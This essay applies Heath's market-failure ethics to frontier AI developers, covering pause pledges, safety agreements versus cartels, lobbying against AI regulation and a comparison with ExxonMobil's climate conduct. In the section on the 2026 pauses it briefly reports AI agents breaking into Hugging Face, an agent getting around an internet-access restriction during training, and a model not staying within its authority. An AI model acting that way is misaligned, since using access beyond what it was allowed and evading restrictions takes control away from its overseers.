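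Anthropic's recent policy shows how the argument can weaken a commitment. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

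There is a case for the change, because a developer that pauses alone in a close race gives up the most and may only hand the lead to somebody else. But in Armstrong's model, safety also falls furthest when the race is close, so the new policy drops the pledge when the danger is greatest. A promise to pause if rivals did the same would have been better, because Anthropic would not have had to pause alone and its rivals would have had a reason to join. Under Heath's theory, Anthropic still has a duty to reduce the risk when it has no lead, whatever its policy promises. The size of its lead affects how much a pause would achieve and how much Anthropic would give up by pausing.

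### The pauses of 2026

Developers often suggest that restraint would leave them unable to compete. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, made a similar argument when the Irish parliament asked about his bank's reckless lending before the 2008 crash. Silver and Garofalo quote him as saying that if the bank had stopped lending, its customers would have gone to competitors within a week. Gleeson also admitted that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did. He was probably right that one bank couldn't have prevented the bubble, but by his own account his bank could have survived by staying out of it.

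In the summer of 2026, two competing AI developers paused some of their work over safety concerns. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account, says that it also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

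OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authority.

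These pauses disprove the claim that a leading developer can't stop at all. Anthropic also remained attractive to investors. When it later filed to sell shares, CBS News put its expected value at more than $1 trillion. The pauses are also evidence against Tan's prediction that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, won't deter developers from racing. The incidents of 2026 were much smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind, but they still led two developers to stop some of their work.

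However, the evidence covers only short and partial pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Both companies had also just suffered embarrassing incidents, so stopping may have been in their own interest. A pause of a few weeks to repair a fault is weak evidence that a developer could wait a year while its rivals continued. A developer can therefore no longer claim that competition forces it to skip a few weeks of tests, but it might still have a case against a much longer delay.

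Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed broader measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He wanted developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

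A company can take the first of these steps alone without giving up much, and doing so could help with the second. If evaluators inside the companies could confirm that all of them were being careful, each would have less reason to fear being careful alone. Altman's promise is also a small example of one developer answering another's restraint with its own. But neither promise slows anyone down, and agreeing that the industry should slow down doesn't change what a developer earns by going faster than the rest. The developers would have to agree on an actual limit.

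### Agreements between rivals

Heath forbids firms to collude, and a joint limit on AI development looks like collusion. In the two-firm game, each firm earns 4 when they compete and 5 when they agree to hold back, whether the agreement concerns prices or safety. So an agreement isn't shown to be a cartel just because developers would profit from it. The relevant difference is the effect on outsiders. An agreement on prices takes away the 10 they would have gained from competition, while an agreement on safety spares them a loss of 20.

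Heath's rule against collusion protects the benefits that outsiders get from competition. When the competition would harm outsiders, the rule has no such benefits to protect, and the duty to minimize externalities favours an agreement among the competitors.

Competition law is less permissive. Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018), in *Doing Good Together*, observe that firms sometimes feel they could best meet their responsibilities to workers, the environment and local communities by cooperating. On a purely economic reading of competition law, such cooperation is suspect because it may raise prices for consumers. In 2013, for example, the Dutch competition authority objected to energy companies' joint plan to close old coal power stations, judging that consumers would lose more from higher electricity prices than they would gain from cleaner air.

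American courts have been strict too. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that firms can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A developer that defended a private agreement to slow down on safety grounds would face the same precedent, even though the engineers had an obvious interest in higher fees and their ban was a crude way to make buildings safe.

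Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors say an agreement is for safety, since any cartel can say that. An agreement's terms are better evidence of its purpose than its members' description of it.

| Question | Suggests a safety limit | Suggests a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | A dangerous step, such as releasing a model that fails a published test for helping to make pathogens | Prices, customers or the number of products |
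| Could each firm do it alone? | No, because a careful firm would lose too much to the others | Yes, but the firms would earn less |
| Who sets and checks the limit? | A body independent of the firms, which publishes its reasons | The firms, in private |
| How does it treat newcomers? | They can compete if they meet the same standard at a reasonable cost | It keeps them out |
| When does it end? | When the danger falls or better safeguards become available | When the firms no longer profit from it |

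These conditions rule out some agreements that developers might sincerely want. If every developer promised to release only one model a year, the danger might fall, but prices would probably rise, and a developer with a very safe model would have to hold it back. An agreement not to release models that fail a specific test would still let developers compete on price, quality and even speed.

An agreement should also prevent more harm than it causes. In the earlier example of a model with large external benefits, a year's delay did more harm than good, so a joint delay there would be a mistake even if every developer had agreed to it purely for safety. The case for a joint delay is much stronger when the danger is greater or when the delay gives developers time to build a safeguard they lack.

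Developers can start cooperating without an agreement on pace. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, or admitting outside evaluators, restricts neither prices nor output and should raise fewer legal problems. To agree on pace, they should publish their proposal and ask legislators or competition authorities for permission. A secret pact would be hard to distinguish from a cartel, and Heath also requires them to respect the spirit of the law. A developer waiting for permission still has to install the safeguards it can afford on its own.

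## How to judge lobbying against risk regulation

The main excuse for leaving out a safeguard is that a developer who installs it alone would lose business. A law requiring every developer to install it would remove that excuse, and developers can help pass such a law or try to stop it. Heath's 2014 list of managers' duties includes not opposing regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections.

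### Why blocking a rule can do more harm than omitting a safeguard

Suppose five developers each face the choice from the worked case. A safeguard costs each of them $100 million and would reduce the expected harm to other people by $1.2 billion, but none will install it voluntarily. A bill that would require all five to install it has a 60 percent chance of passing. One developer can cut that chance to 30 percent by spending $20 million on lobbying.

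The lobbying saves this developer an expected $30 million, for a net gain of $10 million. Other people lose $1.8 billion, which is 30 percent of the $6 billion of protection that the bill would have given them. That loss is 1.5 times the harm the developer does by omitting its own safeguard. Néron (2015), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, describes such lobbying as the entrenchment of market failures. He credits the business ethicist Wayne Norman with the point that a firm that changes the rules affects its whole industry and so can do more damage than one firm that misbehaves.

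The other four developers also save an expected $30 million each, without spending anything. Together the five would gain from any campaign costing less than $150 million. The people at risk lose far more in total, but the loss averages only about 23 cents each across 8 billion people. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. Legislators will therefore probably hear more from the developers than from the people at risk.

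People can rarely measure how much a lobbying campaign changed a bill's chances, and lobbying against a bill that would have failed anyway does no extra harm. But the developer still loses its excuse for cutting safety under competitive pressure, because on Heath's view that excuse depends on having supported rules against such cuts.

Heath thinks the problem extends well beyond a few firms. He complains that the standard textbooks on business strategy mostly teach executives to make money by "creating and sustaining market failures" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book).

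### How far the licence to compete extends

Néron argues that society lets firms act selfishly only within a particular contest, under its rules, and on condition that the contest benefits others. He is replying to some defenders of lobbying, who say that if firms serve the public by pursuing profit in the market, they should pursue it in the legislature too. A seller has to offer buyers something better to beat a rival, but a firm can persuade a legislator to drop a pollution rule without offering the people downstream anything.

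Néron borrows an example from the economist and theologian Daniel Finn. Universities in the northern United States could propose that all college ice hockey teams practise outdoors on natural ice. Their teams would win more often, because southern teams would have almost nowhere to practise. Few people would object if the northern universities trained harder than their rivals, but this proposal would change the rules in their favour and make the sport worse.

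On Néron's account, firms may not use political influence to create or preserve market failures. They also have a positive duty to help regulators correct failures in their own industry, at least by supplying information. He accepts that this would radically change how businesses behave in politics, and reports that Heath calls the implications almost utopian. The account also gives little guidance on political activity unrelated to market failure, such as Apple and Google's support in 2008 for opponents of a Californian ban on gay marriage.

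Many critics of corporate lobbying care more about equality than efficiency. John Rawls held that citizens should have roughly equal chances to influence politics, whatever their wealth. Néron cites a study of Fortune 500 companies in which at least 83 percent of executives and directors had made political donations. Some political scientists see such donations as investments in favourable laws. Others think donors mainly want to express their views, and if they are right, part of the worry about equality is misplaced.

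The political theorists Amit Ron and Abraham Singer offer a third account in their 2024 book, *Everyone's Business*. According to Néron's (2025) review, they treat firms as subcontractors in a democratic society, free to pursue profit as long as they don't damage the democratic processes through which citizens settle their disagreements. Lobbying can help those processes by informing legislators, but Ron and Singer call opaque lobbying corruption because it leaves citizens "in the dark" about decisions that concern them.

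ECGI's *Business ethics is inherently political* (2026), a report on a lecture that Singer gave in March, compares the firm to a boxer, who may punch his opponent but not the referee. It sets out three duties for firms: to respect the spirit of democratic laws, to open decisions with large public consequences to scrutiny, and to think about how their conduct affects democracy. To make sure firms fulfill the third duty, Singer suggests splitting authority over such decisions, requiring a period of deliberation and including people from outside the firm.

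These accounts disagree about some cases. A developer that openly argues against a good safety rule and wins breaches Heath's duty, but not necessarily Ron and Singer's. If it secretly arranges for the rule to pass, it does not breach Heath's duty, but Ron and Singer would call the secrecy corrupt. The people at risk have an interest both in the safeguard and in knowing who decides about it, so it seems reasonable to consider both a campaign's aim and its openness.

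Néron doubts that firms can regulate themselves as Ron and Singer hope, because their governance and incentives protect them from democratic scrutiny. This doubt applies equally to Heath's duty and to Néron's own version of it. It is a good reason to want lobbying disclosure laws, but it doesn't show that the duty is mistaken.

### Whether to blame the government instead

Rent-seeking is the economic term for trying to gain wealth through political favours, such as a tariff on a rival's imports. In *An Absurd Tax on our Fellow Citizens*, Jaworski (2013) argues that Heath is wrong to list tariffs and quotas among market failures. Because politicians impose tariffs and quotas, he calls the resulting waste a government failure. He thinks the distinction matters for identifying who is mainly responsible and what needs reform.

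A developer could defend its lobbying by arguing that legislators have a duty to the public while it has a duty to its shareholders, so legislators are at fault if they give in to bad arguments. Jaworski rejects this defence. He imagines Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, using it to justify the bank's efforts to secure favours such as bailouts. He argues that even if officials are the main wrongdoers, a firm that presses them to waste public money is inducing them to break the public's trust. Nor can the firm appeal to its shareholders, because people can't authorize an agent to do what would be wrong for them to do themselves. Jaworski therefore wants to extend Heath's theory to cover government failures rather than excuse firms from it.

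His argument also fits lobbying for a tariff better than lobbying against a safety bill. A tariff creates new waste, whereas a legislature that rejects a safety bill fails to remove a danger that already exists. A developer that defeats the bill therefore helps to preserve a market failure and may also contribute to a government failure. The Utah bill died in 2026 after the White House opposed it. If officials acted on their own initiative, developers did not breach Heath's duty by benefiting from the result, but if developers asked them to act, they share the responsibility.

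Jaworski also proposes a neutral definition of rent-seeking as seeking profit from political actors' decisions, whether or not the result is wasteful. He counts safety regulations among the things firms can seek this way. He thinks managers should generally avoid rent-seeking if it reliably causes waste, but may pursue it when it would make society better off. He warns that managers will find such cases hard to identify, partly because they are biased in their own favour.

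### Why firms may sometimes oppose a rule

Bad rules can also do harm, and can even lead to deaths if they delay useful medicines. In the earlier example of a model with large external benefits, a one-year delay prevented 5 units of expected harm but gave up 20 units of benefit. A bill that imposed this delay would leave people worse off despite having the right aim. In *Government Failure*, Winston (2006) reviewed the evidence on the economic effects of policies meant to correct market failures. He found that governments often intervene where no significant failure exists, and that many policies that address a real failure could have corrected it at much lower cost. His evidence is older than frontier AI and can't show whether a particular AI bill is a mistake, but it makes it implausible that firms have a duty to accept every well-meant rule.

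Developers also know things that legislators need to know. David Silver, a business ethicist, quotes the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's warning that a society whose business sector had no voice would be "dangerously uninformed about itself". An official who has never trained a model may not realize that a proposed test is useless or that a cheaper one exists. However, developers decide which of this knowledge to share. *Does Corporate Lobbying Benefit Society?* (2022) contrasts scholars who see corporate engagement in politics as a healthy part of democracy with critics who think it erodes democracy.

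The last defence is that lobbying is speech. Individuals may join together to express their views and petition the government, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the US Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend money on advertisements for or against candidates. But a legal right to say something doesn't make saying it morally acceptable. A newspaper may have a legal right to print a misleading story and still wrong its readers. Jaworski even treats the constitutional protection of lobbying as a reason for moral restraint, since the law can't do much to restrain it.

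These arguments count against reading Heath's duty literally, which would forbid firms from opposing any rule with the right aim, however clumsy. His theory doesn't require that reading. If the purpose is to reduce waste, a developer may oppose a rule that would cause more waste than it prevents. But defeating the rule leaves the market failure in place, and Néron's positive duty then requires the developer to help find a better rule.

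### Testing a developer's opposition

Five questions can help to separate this kind of opposition from the kind Heath forbids:

- Does the rule address a real market failure?
- Does the developer object to the rule's design or to its aim?
- Does it take the same position in public and in private?
- Does it offer an alternative that would reduce the risk as much?
- Would the rule shut out smaller rivals?

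A ban on AI translation to protect translators' incomes would not address a market failure, because the translators' loss is a pecuniary externality. Heath's duty would leave developers free to oppose the ban, though other moral theories might not. Rules against catastrophic misuse or the theft of dangerous models do address a market failure.

Legislators can test whether a developer objects only to a rule's design by asking what wording it would accept. For example, a developer could fairly have complained that the duty of reasonable care in California's SB 1047 was too vague. If legislators had replaced the phrase with a list of safeguards and the developer had then complained that the list was too rigid, it would probably have been objecting to any duty at all. Both complaints could also have been reasonable, but then the developer should have been able to suggest wording that avoided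 both problems.

Comparing a developer's lobbying with what it tells other audiences can help show whether its position is consistent. Anthropic, for example, has warned investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that has given this warning can't honestly tell a legislature that such an incident is too far-fetched to regulate. The comparison should also include groups that the developer funds. Néron mentions "Astroturf" organizations, which claim to represent ordinary citizens but serve corporate interests. A developer that publicly praises a bill while funding a group that attacks it is taking both sides, and only the attack is likely to affect its profits.

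An alternative to a proposed rule has to reduce the risk by about as much as the rule would. If a developer cites the voluntary White House accord as a reason to reject a binding law, it should explain what would happen to a company that broke its promise. Similarly, an offer to fund research on safeguards is a poor substitute for a duty to install one that already exists.

The table applies these questions to the American measures described earlier. The objections are illustrations, not positions that particular companies have taken.

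| Measure | An acceptable position | A position that breaches Heath's duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Reasonable care" is too vague, so list the required safeguards | No duty of care is needed, although investors have heard that the danger is real |
| California SB 53 | A better form of safety report would tell the public more | Raise the revenue threshold so that our company is exempt |
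| New York RAISE Act | Accept a short notice within 72 hours and a full report later | Drop incident reports because they embarrass the industry |
| Federal override of state laws | Replace state rules with national ones that protect people at least as well | Remove state rules and put nothing comparable in their place |
| California SB 813 (not passed in 2025) | Protect certified developers in court only if certification is strict | Support the protection and lobby for lax certification |

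### One national rulebook

In the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws, developers have a reasonable argument for uniform rules, since 50 different reporting forms would cost money without making anyone safer. A single state also has a weak claim to decide for the whole country. Broadband Breakfast reported that the technology trade group CCIA has argued for uniform rules.

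When one state's law is just a stricter version of another's, however, having two laws may add little burden. A developer that always reports safety incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Uniformity is worth much more when two laws conflict, for example if one state required a developer to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret.

A national law can let states set stricter rules, which makes it a floor, or forbid them to, which makes it a ceiling. Suppose a national law would remove 20 percent of the worked case's $12 billion of expected harm and a stricter state law would remove 30 percent. A ceiling would then give up $1.2 billion of protection, a very bad trade for the public if it saved developers $50 million in paperwork. People outside the state would lose protection too, because a developer that improves its security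 to satisfy California protects its model from thieves everywhere.

The FRONTIER Act originally set a ceiling on how strict state rules could be, while Lori Trahan's later outline would set only a floor. A developer that only wants consistent rules should be willing to accept the original version if its duties are as strict as those it replaces. If the developer supports the ceiling no matter what the national law requires, it probably wants weaker rules.

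### When developers support regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when a public authority comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. Adam Smith had a similar suspicion. Jaworski's title quotes Smith's remark that dealers who limit competition can levy "an absurd tax" on everyone else.

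Suppose a licence to train powerful models costs $50 million a year in tests and paperwork. That would be 0.5 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, and half of revenue for a newcomer that takes in $100 million. If the newcomer gave up and its customers brought the large developer an extra $200 million a year in profit, the large developer would gain $150 million a year from the rule after paying for its own licence.

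This gain does not prove that the rule is bad. The tests might also prevent $1.2 billion of expected harm, in which case legislators should want them regardless of who profits. But the large developer would have a motive to support the rule even if it cared nothing about safety, so its support is weak evidence of good faith. Better evidence would come from its response to a version of the rule that protected the public equally well but gave newcomers free access to a government testing laboratory. If it supported the first version and opposed the second, it would be defending its market share.

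SB 53 reduces this problem with its $500 million revenue threshold, since a $50 million cost would take at most 10 percent of the revenue of any company above the threshold. But a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much, and a large developer might sincerely object that the threshold leaves out this risk. The developer could show its sincerity by proposing that the government help small companies comply.

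The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition. The rules it wanted could prevent harm to outsiders, but they could also burden smaller rivals more than they burden Microsoft. Examining the proposal's costs for a small company is a better way to judge it than guessing at Microsoft's motives. A developer's call for mandatory national AI rules needs the same examination, and it also matters whether the rules would require anything the developer doesn't already do.

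### Money in elections

Campaign spending is harder to judge than a letter about a bill because it may not mention the bill. A political committee, which raises money to influence elections, could use a developer's donation to run advertisements attacking the legislator who wrote a safety law over her record on taxes. Voters might remove her without learning that AI regulation was the reason for the advertisements. A developer that donated to weaken the law would breach Heath's duty, and by hiding that purpose it would also fail Ron and Singer's test.

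The accounts differ more sharply on spending in favour of a good rule. Suppose a developer spends $50 million to elect candidates who support a law that would require the safeguard from the worked case. On Néron's account, firms ought to support this goal. From an egalitarian point of view, the developer has still used its wealth to gain far more influence than a citizen could. According to ECGI's report on Singer's lecture, replacing democratic procedure with private judgment erodes political equality even when the motives are good.

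The developer could answer that its rivals are already funding the other side. James Madison hoped that competing interest groups would check one another, and a donation from a careful developer may prevent a reckless one from winning unopposed. But two rich companies can balance each other and still leave everyone else, including the people who bear most of the risk, with very little influence.

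A developer can avoid most of this conflict by contributing information instead of money. It can testify for a rule, publish its letters to legislators and show them test results that support the rule. If it donates, it should at least put its name on the advertisements it pays for and say which law it hopes to pass.

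## A test of the method on fossil fuel companies

Fossil fuel companies are a useful test of Heath's method because almost all economists accept that carbon dioxide emissions are an externality, and because the evidence of what the companies knew, said and lobbied for goes back decades. If the method led to absurd conclusions about them, it would deserve little trust in the case of frontier AI, where there is much less evidence.

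### What a ton of carbon dioxide costs other people

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tons of carbon dioxide, which spreads through the atmosphere and can trap heat for centuries. The buyer pays for the oil but not for the resulting damage, such as crops lost to drought on another continent. The people affected can't bargain with the buyer, since there are billions of them and many are not yet born.

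Economists call their estimate of this damage the social cost of carbon, which Resources for the Future's *The Social Cost of Carbon* defines as the economic damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, researchers estimate how much the extra ton will warm the world in each future year and what people will lose as a result. They then convert those losses to their value today and add them up.

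The conversion makes a large difference, because economists give less weight to losses that come later. If they discount by 3 percent a year, a loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as $52 today. At 2 percent it counts as $138. For several years the US government used 3 percent and put the cost at $51 a ton. Sustainable Brands' *Study Finds Social Cost of Carbon More Than Triple the Current Federal Estimate* reports that a team led by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, and the University of California, Berkeley, put it at $185 using 2 percent. The team's figure falls to $80 at 3 percent, so most of the gap between its estimate and the government's comes from the discount rate. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also used 2 percent and adopted a figure of $190.

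Estimates also depend on which losses researchers count. In UC San Diego's *Study finds ocean impacts nearly double economic cost of climate change*, including damage to the oceans raises the estimated cost per ton from $51 to $97.20. That damage includes the value people place on the mere existence of marine life. *$10 Trillion in Carbon Cost*, an article about a 2026 study in *Nature*, gives much higher figures for a ton emitted in 1990, with about $180 of damage by 2020 and another $1,840 by 2100.

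American agencies had used such estimates to assess regulations since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Trump administration has almost ended the practice. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) says the calculation has "a poor basis in empirical science". *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the guidance withdrew the $190 figure and told agencies not to put a price on climate damage unless a statute plainly requires it. Argus Media reports that even then, agencies should normally count only damage inside the United States.

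In February 2026, the EPA also rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the vehicle emission standards based on it. Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the agency said it lacked legal authority to set such standards to address global climate change. The agency also said the standards made no material difference to the dangers, although its own analysis found that rescinding them would increase emissions. None of these decisions changed how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does, so a company that valued the damage at $190 in 2024 and at nothing in 2026 would be basing its estimate on politics rather than evidence.

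### How much emitters pay

The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies worldwide. Some tax emissions, and others require emitters to hold tradable permits. Together they cover just over 29 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a ton. If other emitters pay nothing, the average across all emissions is about $6 a ton, which is 12 percent of the $51 estimate and 3 percent of the $185 estimate.

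Emitters pay less than this because governments give some permits away. A company with free permits still has a reason to cut emissions, since it can sell the permits it doesn't need, but the public receives no payment for the harm. Governments collected $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, or about $2.60 for each of the 41.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide the world emitted in 2024. Governments can also end carbon prices. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that carbon tax revenue fell by 20 percent, mostly because Canada ended its federal fuel charge.

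These figures leave out ordinary fuel taxes, which also discourage emissions, and fuel subsidies, which encourage them. But they suggest roughly 88 to 97 percent of the harm is unpriced. That is close to the share in the worked AI case, where a developer worth $1 trillion left 92 percent of the expected harm unpriced and a smaller one left 99.6 percent.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

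The best evidence about what an oil company knew comes from *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023). The paper covers 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by scientists at Exxon and at ExxonMobil, the company formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999. Twelve of these documents, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of global temperature. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, and the other four came from outside research.

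Supran and his co-authors compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if any difference was within the margin of statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed (63 percent). When they counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed (83 percent). A projection from a sound climate model can still fail if its author guessed future emissions wrongly. When they corrected for such errors, 12 of the 16 passed.

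On average, ExxonMobil's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". A projection that Exxon circulated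 widely among its managers in 1982 implied a difference of 1.3°C.

ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. According to Scientific American, he also said that the company's climate research had produced almost 150 papers, over 50 of them peer-reviewed and open to the public. Spitler also cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge praised the company's "culture of disciplined analysis". But Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023) notes that the ruling was about whether ExxonMobil had deceived investors about its finances, which the state failed to prove. The judge wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

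Spitler's reply fairly answers the charge that the company kept its science secret. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and outside scientists had reached much the same results. But the reply does not explain why chief executives told the public that the models were worthless while the company's own models were performing well. Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their selection of quotations, but readers can compare the projections with the temperature record themselves.

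The case also clarifies Heath's rule against creating information asymmetries. ExxonMobil had little knowledge that climate scientists lacked, but most drivers, investors and voters knew much less. The company widened the gap between what it knew and what they believed by promoting doubts that its own research did not support. An AI developer could do the same by publishing accurate technical papers that few people read while its executives told the public that the danger was imaginary.

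### Money spent against climate policy

Oil companies also paid other organizations to argue against climate policy. In 2006, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, complained that ExxonMobil had given $2.9 million the previous year to 39 groups that, in the Society's view, misrepresented climate science. In 2008, the company said it would stop funding several such groups. In an interview carried by CBS News, Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who worked with Exxon-funded researchers in the 1980s, said the company knew what was going on while "paying people to put out misinformation".

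It is harder to show that this money changed the law. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to estimate the effect of lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have created a national permit scheme in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but it failed in the Senate. Meng and Rode concluded in 2019 that lobbying had reduced its chances of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Their estimate covers lobbying by all kinds of companies on both sides, so it doesn't isolate the damage that oil companies did. BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips joined a business coalition that called for a permit scheme, which suggests that competition did not force oil companies to oppose one.

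ExxonMobil opposed Waxman–Markey but has publicly favoured a carbon tax since 2009. Many economists also prefer a tax, so its opposition could reflect an honest disagreement about policy design. In 2021, however, Greenpeace's journalists secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist who said that a carbon tax would never pass and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. The chief executive, Darren Woods, replied that these comments did not represent the company's position. We can't infer a company's intentions from one lobbyist's remarks. If ExxonMobil spent money to support a carbon tax bill that had a real chance of passing, that would be better evidence of its intentions.

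The industry has also tried to avoid being made to pay by the courts. ExxonMobil faced more than 20 climate lawsuits from state and local governments by early 2023. The Center for Climate Integrity, a watchdog group cited by Michigan Public, found that the industry had sought state laws to stop cities from suing. A company that opposes a carbon price, lawsuits and emission standards without proposing a realistic alternative is defending the externality itself. Heath's duty forbids this even if each objection has some merit on its own.

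### Heath's case for a carbon price

In *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy* (2021), Heath treats climate change as a collective action problem, in which each emitter gains by emitting but the total harms everyone. He thinks governments should solve it by setting a price on emissions close to the social cost of carbon.

The usual argument for such a price, as for any Pigouvian tax, is the utilitarian one that it raises total welfare. In a review of *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy*, Mintz-Woo (2023) explains that Heath instead argues from reciprocity. In a market economy, people contribute to others when they earn money and take from others when they spend it, and prices measure how much each purchase takes. Someone who emits carbon dioxide without paying for it takes more from others than the price reflects.

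Mintz-Woo objects that this doesn't work across generations. If someone sends a basket of goods down a river and the person who receives it sends another basket further downstream, nobody has repaid the first sender. Similarly, people born in 2100 will benefit from emission cuts today but can't repay us. Mintz-Woo thinks Heath's argument comes close to the utilitarian one without reciprocity. The objection matters more for Heath's philosophy than for his policy, since both arguments support a carbon price.

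If governments charged the full social cost, an oil company could safely aim at profit, because its costs would include the harm. Until they do, part of its profit may be taken from other people without payment. But Heath's view of climate change as a collective problem suggests that one company can achieve only so much by restraining itself. Under his account of competitive pressure, that may excuse a company for matching its rivals, but only if it has lobbied for a system that would restrain them all, so a company that fought carbon pricing has lost this excuse.

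### What "minimize" means for an oil company

To minimize its externality, an oil company could cut waste, sell less, charge customers the full cost, support a carbon price or leave the business. These options differ greatly in how much they achieve.

Cutting waste is the simplest step. Oil companies burn off or leak gas at their own wells. If a repair costs $40 for each ton of emissions it prevents, the company should make it even if the social cost is only $51 a ton. A repair that costs $120 a ton is worth making if the social cost is $185, but not if it is $51. The company can use the social cost to make these decisions whether or not a government charges for emissions. But repairs at wells affect only a small part of the harm, since most of the carbon dioxide comes from customers' engines and boilers.

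Companies object that if they sold less oil, rivals would supply it instead, which is partly true. When one company withdraws oil, the world price rises slightly, so rivals pump more and buyers use less. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, the company's oil costs $50 a barrel to produce, and rivals replace two of every three barrels it withdraws. For each barrel the company leaves in the ground, the world burns a third of a barrel less. This prevents about $27 of damage at $185 a ton, or $7 at $51. The cost to society is about $20, the profit the company gives up, because its rivals' extra barrels cost nearly $70 each to produce. Whether the company should withdraw the barrel therefore depends on which estimate of damage per ton is used.

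The answer is clearer for a new field where each barrel would cost $65 to produce. Leaving the field undeveloped would cost only $5 a barrel and would be worthwhile even on the lower estimate. The objection about rivals is therefore a better defence of pumping from cheap existing wells than of drilling expensive new ones.

If only one company charged the full cost, it would achieve no more than if it closed its wells. At $185 a ton, burning a barrel does about $80 of damage, so the company would have to charge $150 for oil that its rivals sold for $70, and nobody would buy it. If every seller had to pay the same charge, customers would have no cheaper supplier, and only those who valued the oil at more than its full cost would keep buying it. Mintz-Woo gives the example of driving an injured person to hospital, where the benefit usually outweighs the harm from the emissions.

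The duty does not generally require companies to leave the business, because some uses of oil are worth their full cost. Leaving may achieve nothing if the company sells its wells to somebody who pumps the same oil. Helping to pass a carbon price could achieve far more. Based on Meng and Rode's figures, each percentage point added to the Waxman–Markey bill's chance of passing was worth about $4.6 billion to society.

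Oil companies also point out that customers burn the fuel. This matters under Coase's reasoning because customers can often reduce the harm most cheaply, for example by insulating their homes. It also supports a carbon price, which would raise what customers pay for fuel, but it doesn't excuse a company that misled those customers about the effects of burning it.

These verdicts are credible on the whole. Under the method, ExxonMobil's misleading statements were clearly wrong, as is any campaign to keep emissions free of charge. But selling petrol in 1982, when farms, ambulances and factories had few alternatives to oil, did not in itself make someone a wrongdoer. The method gives less guidance on paying for damage already done. Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 study notes that an estimate of damage does not by itself show what emitters owe, because compensation is a moral and legal question.

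### Where frontier AI differs

| | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | A long temperature record; main estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about four | No catastrophe so far; plausible estimates of the added risk differ by a factor of 100 |
| Speed of the damage | Builds up over decades | Could come within months or days |
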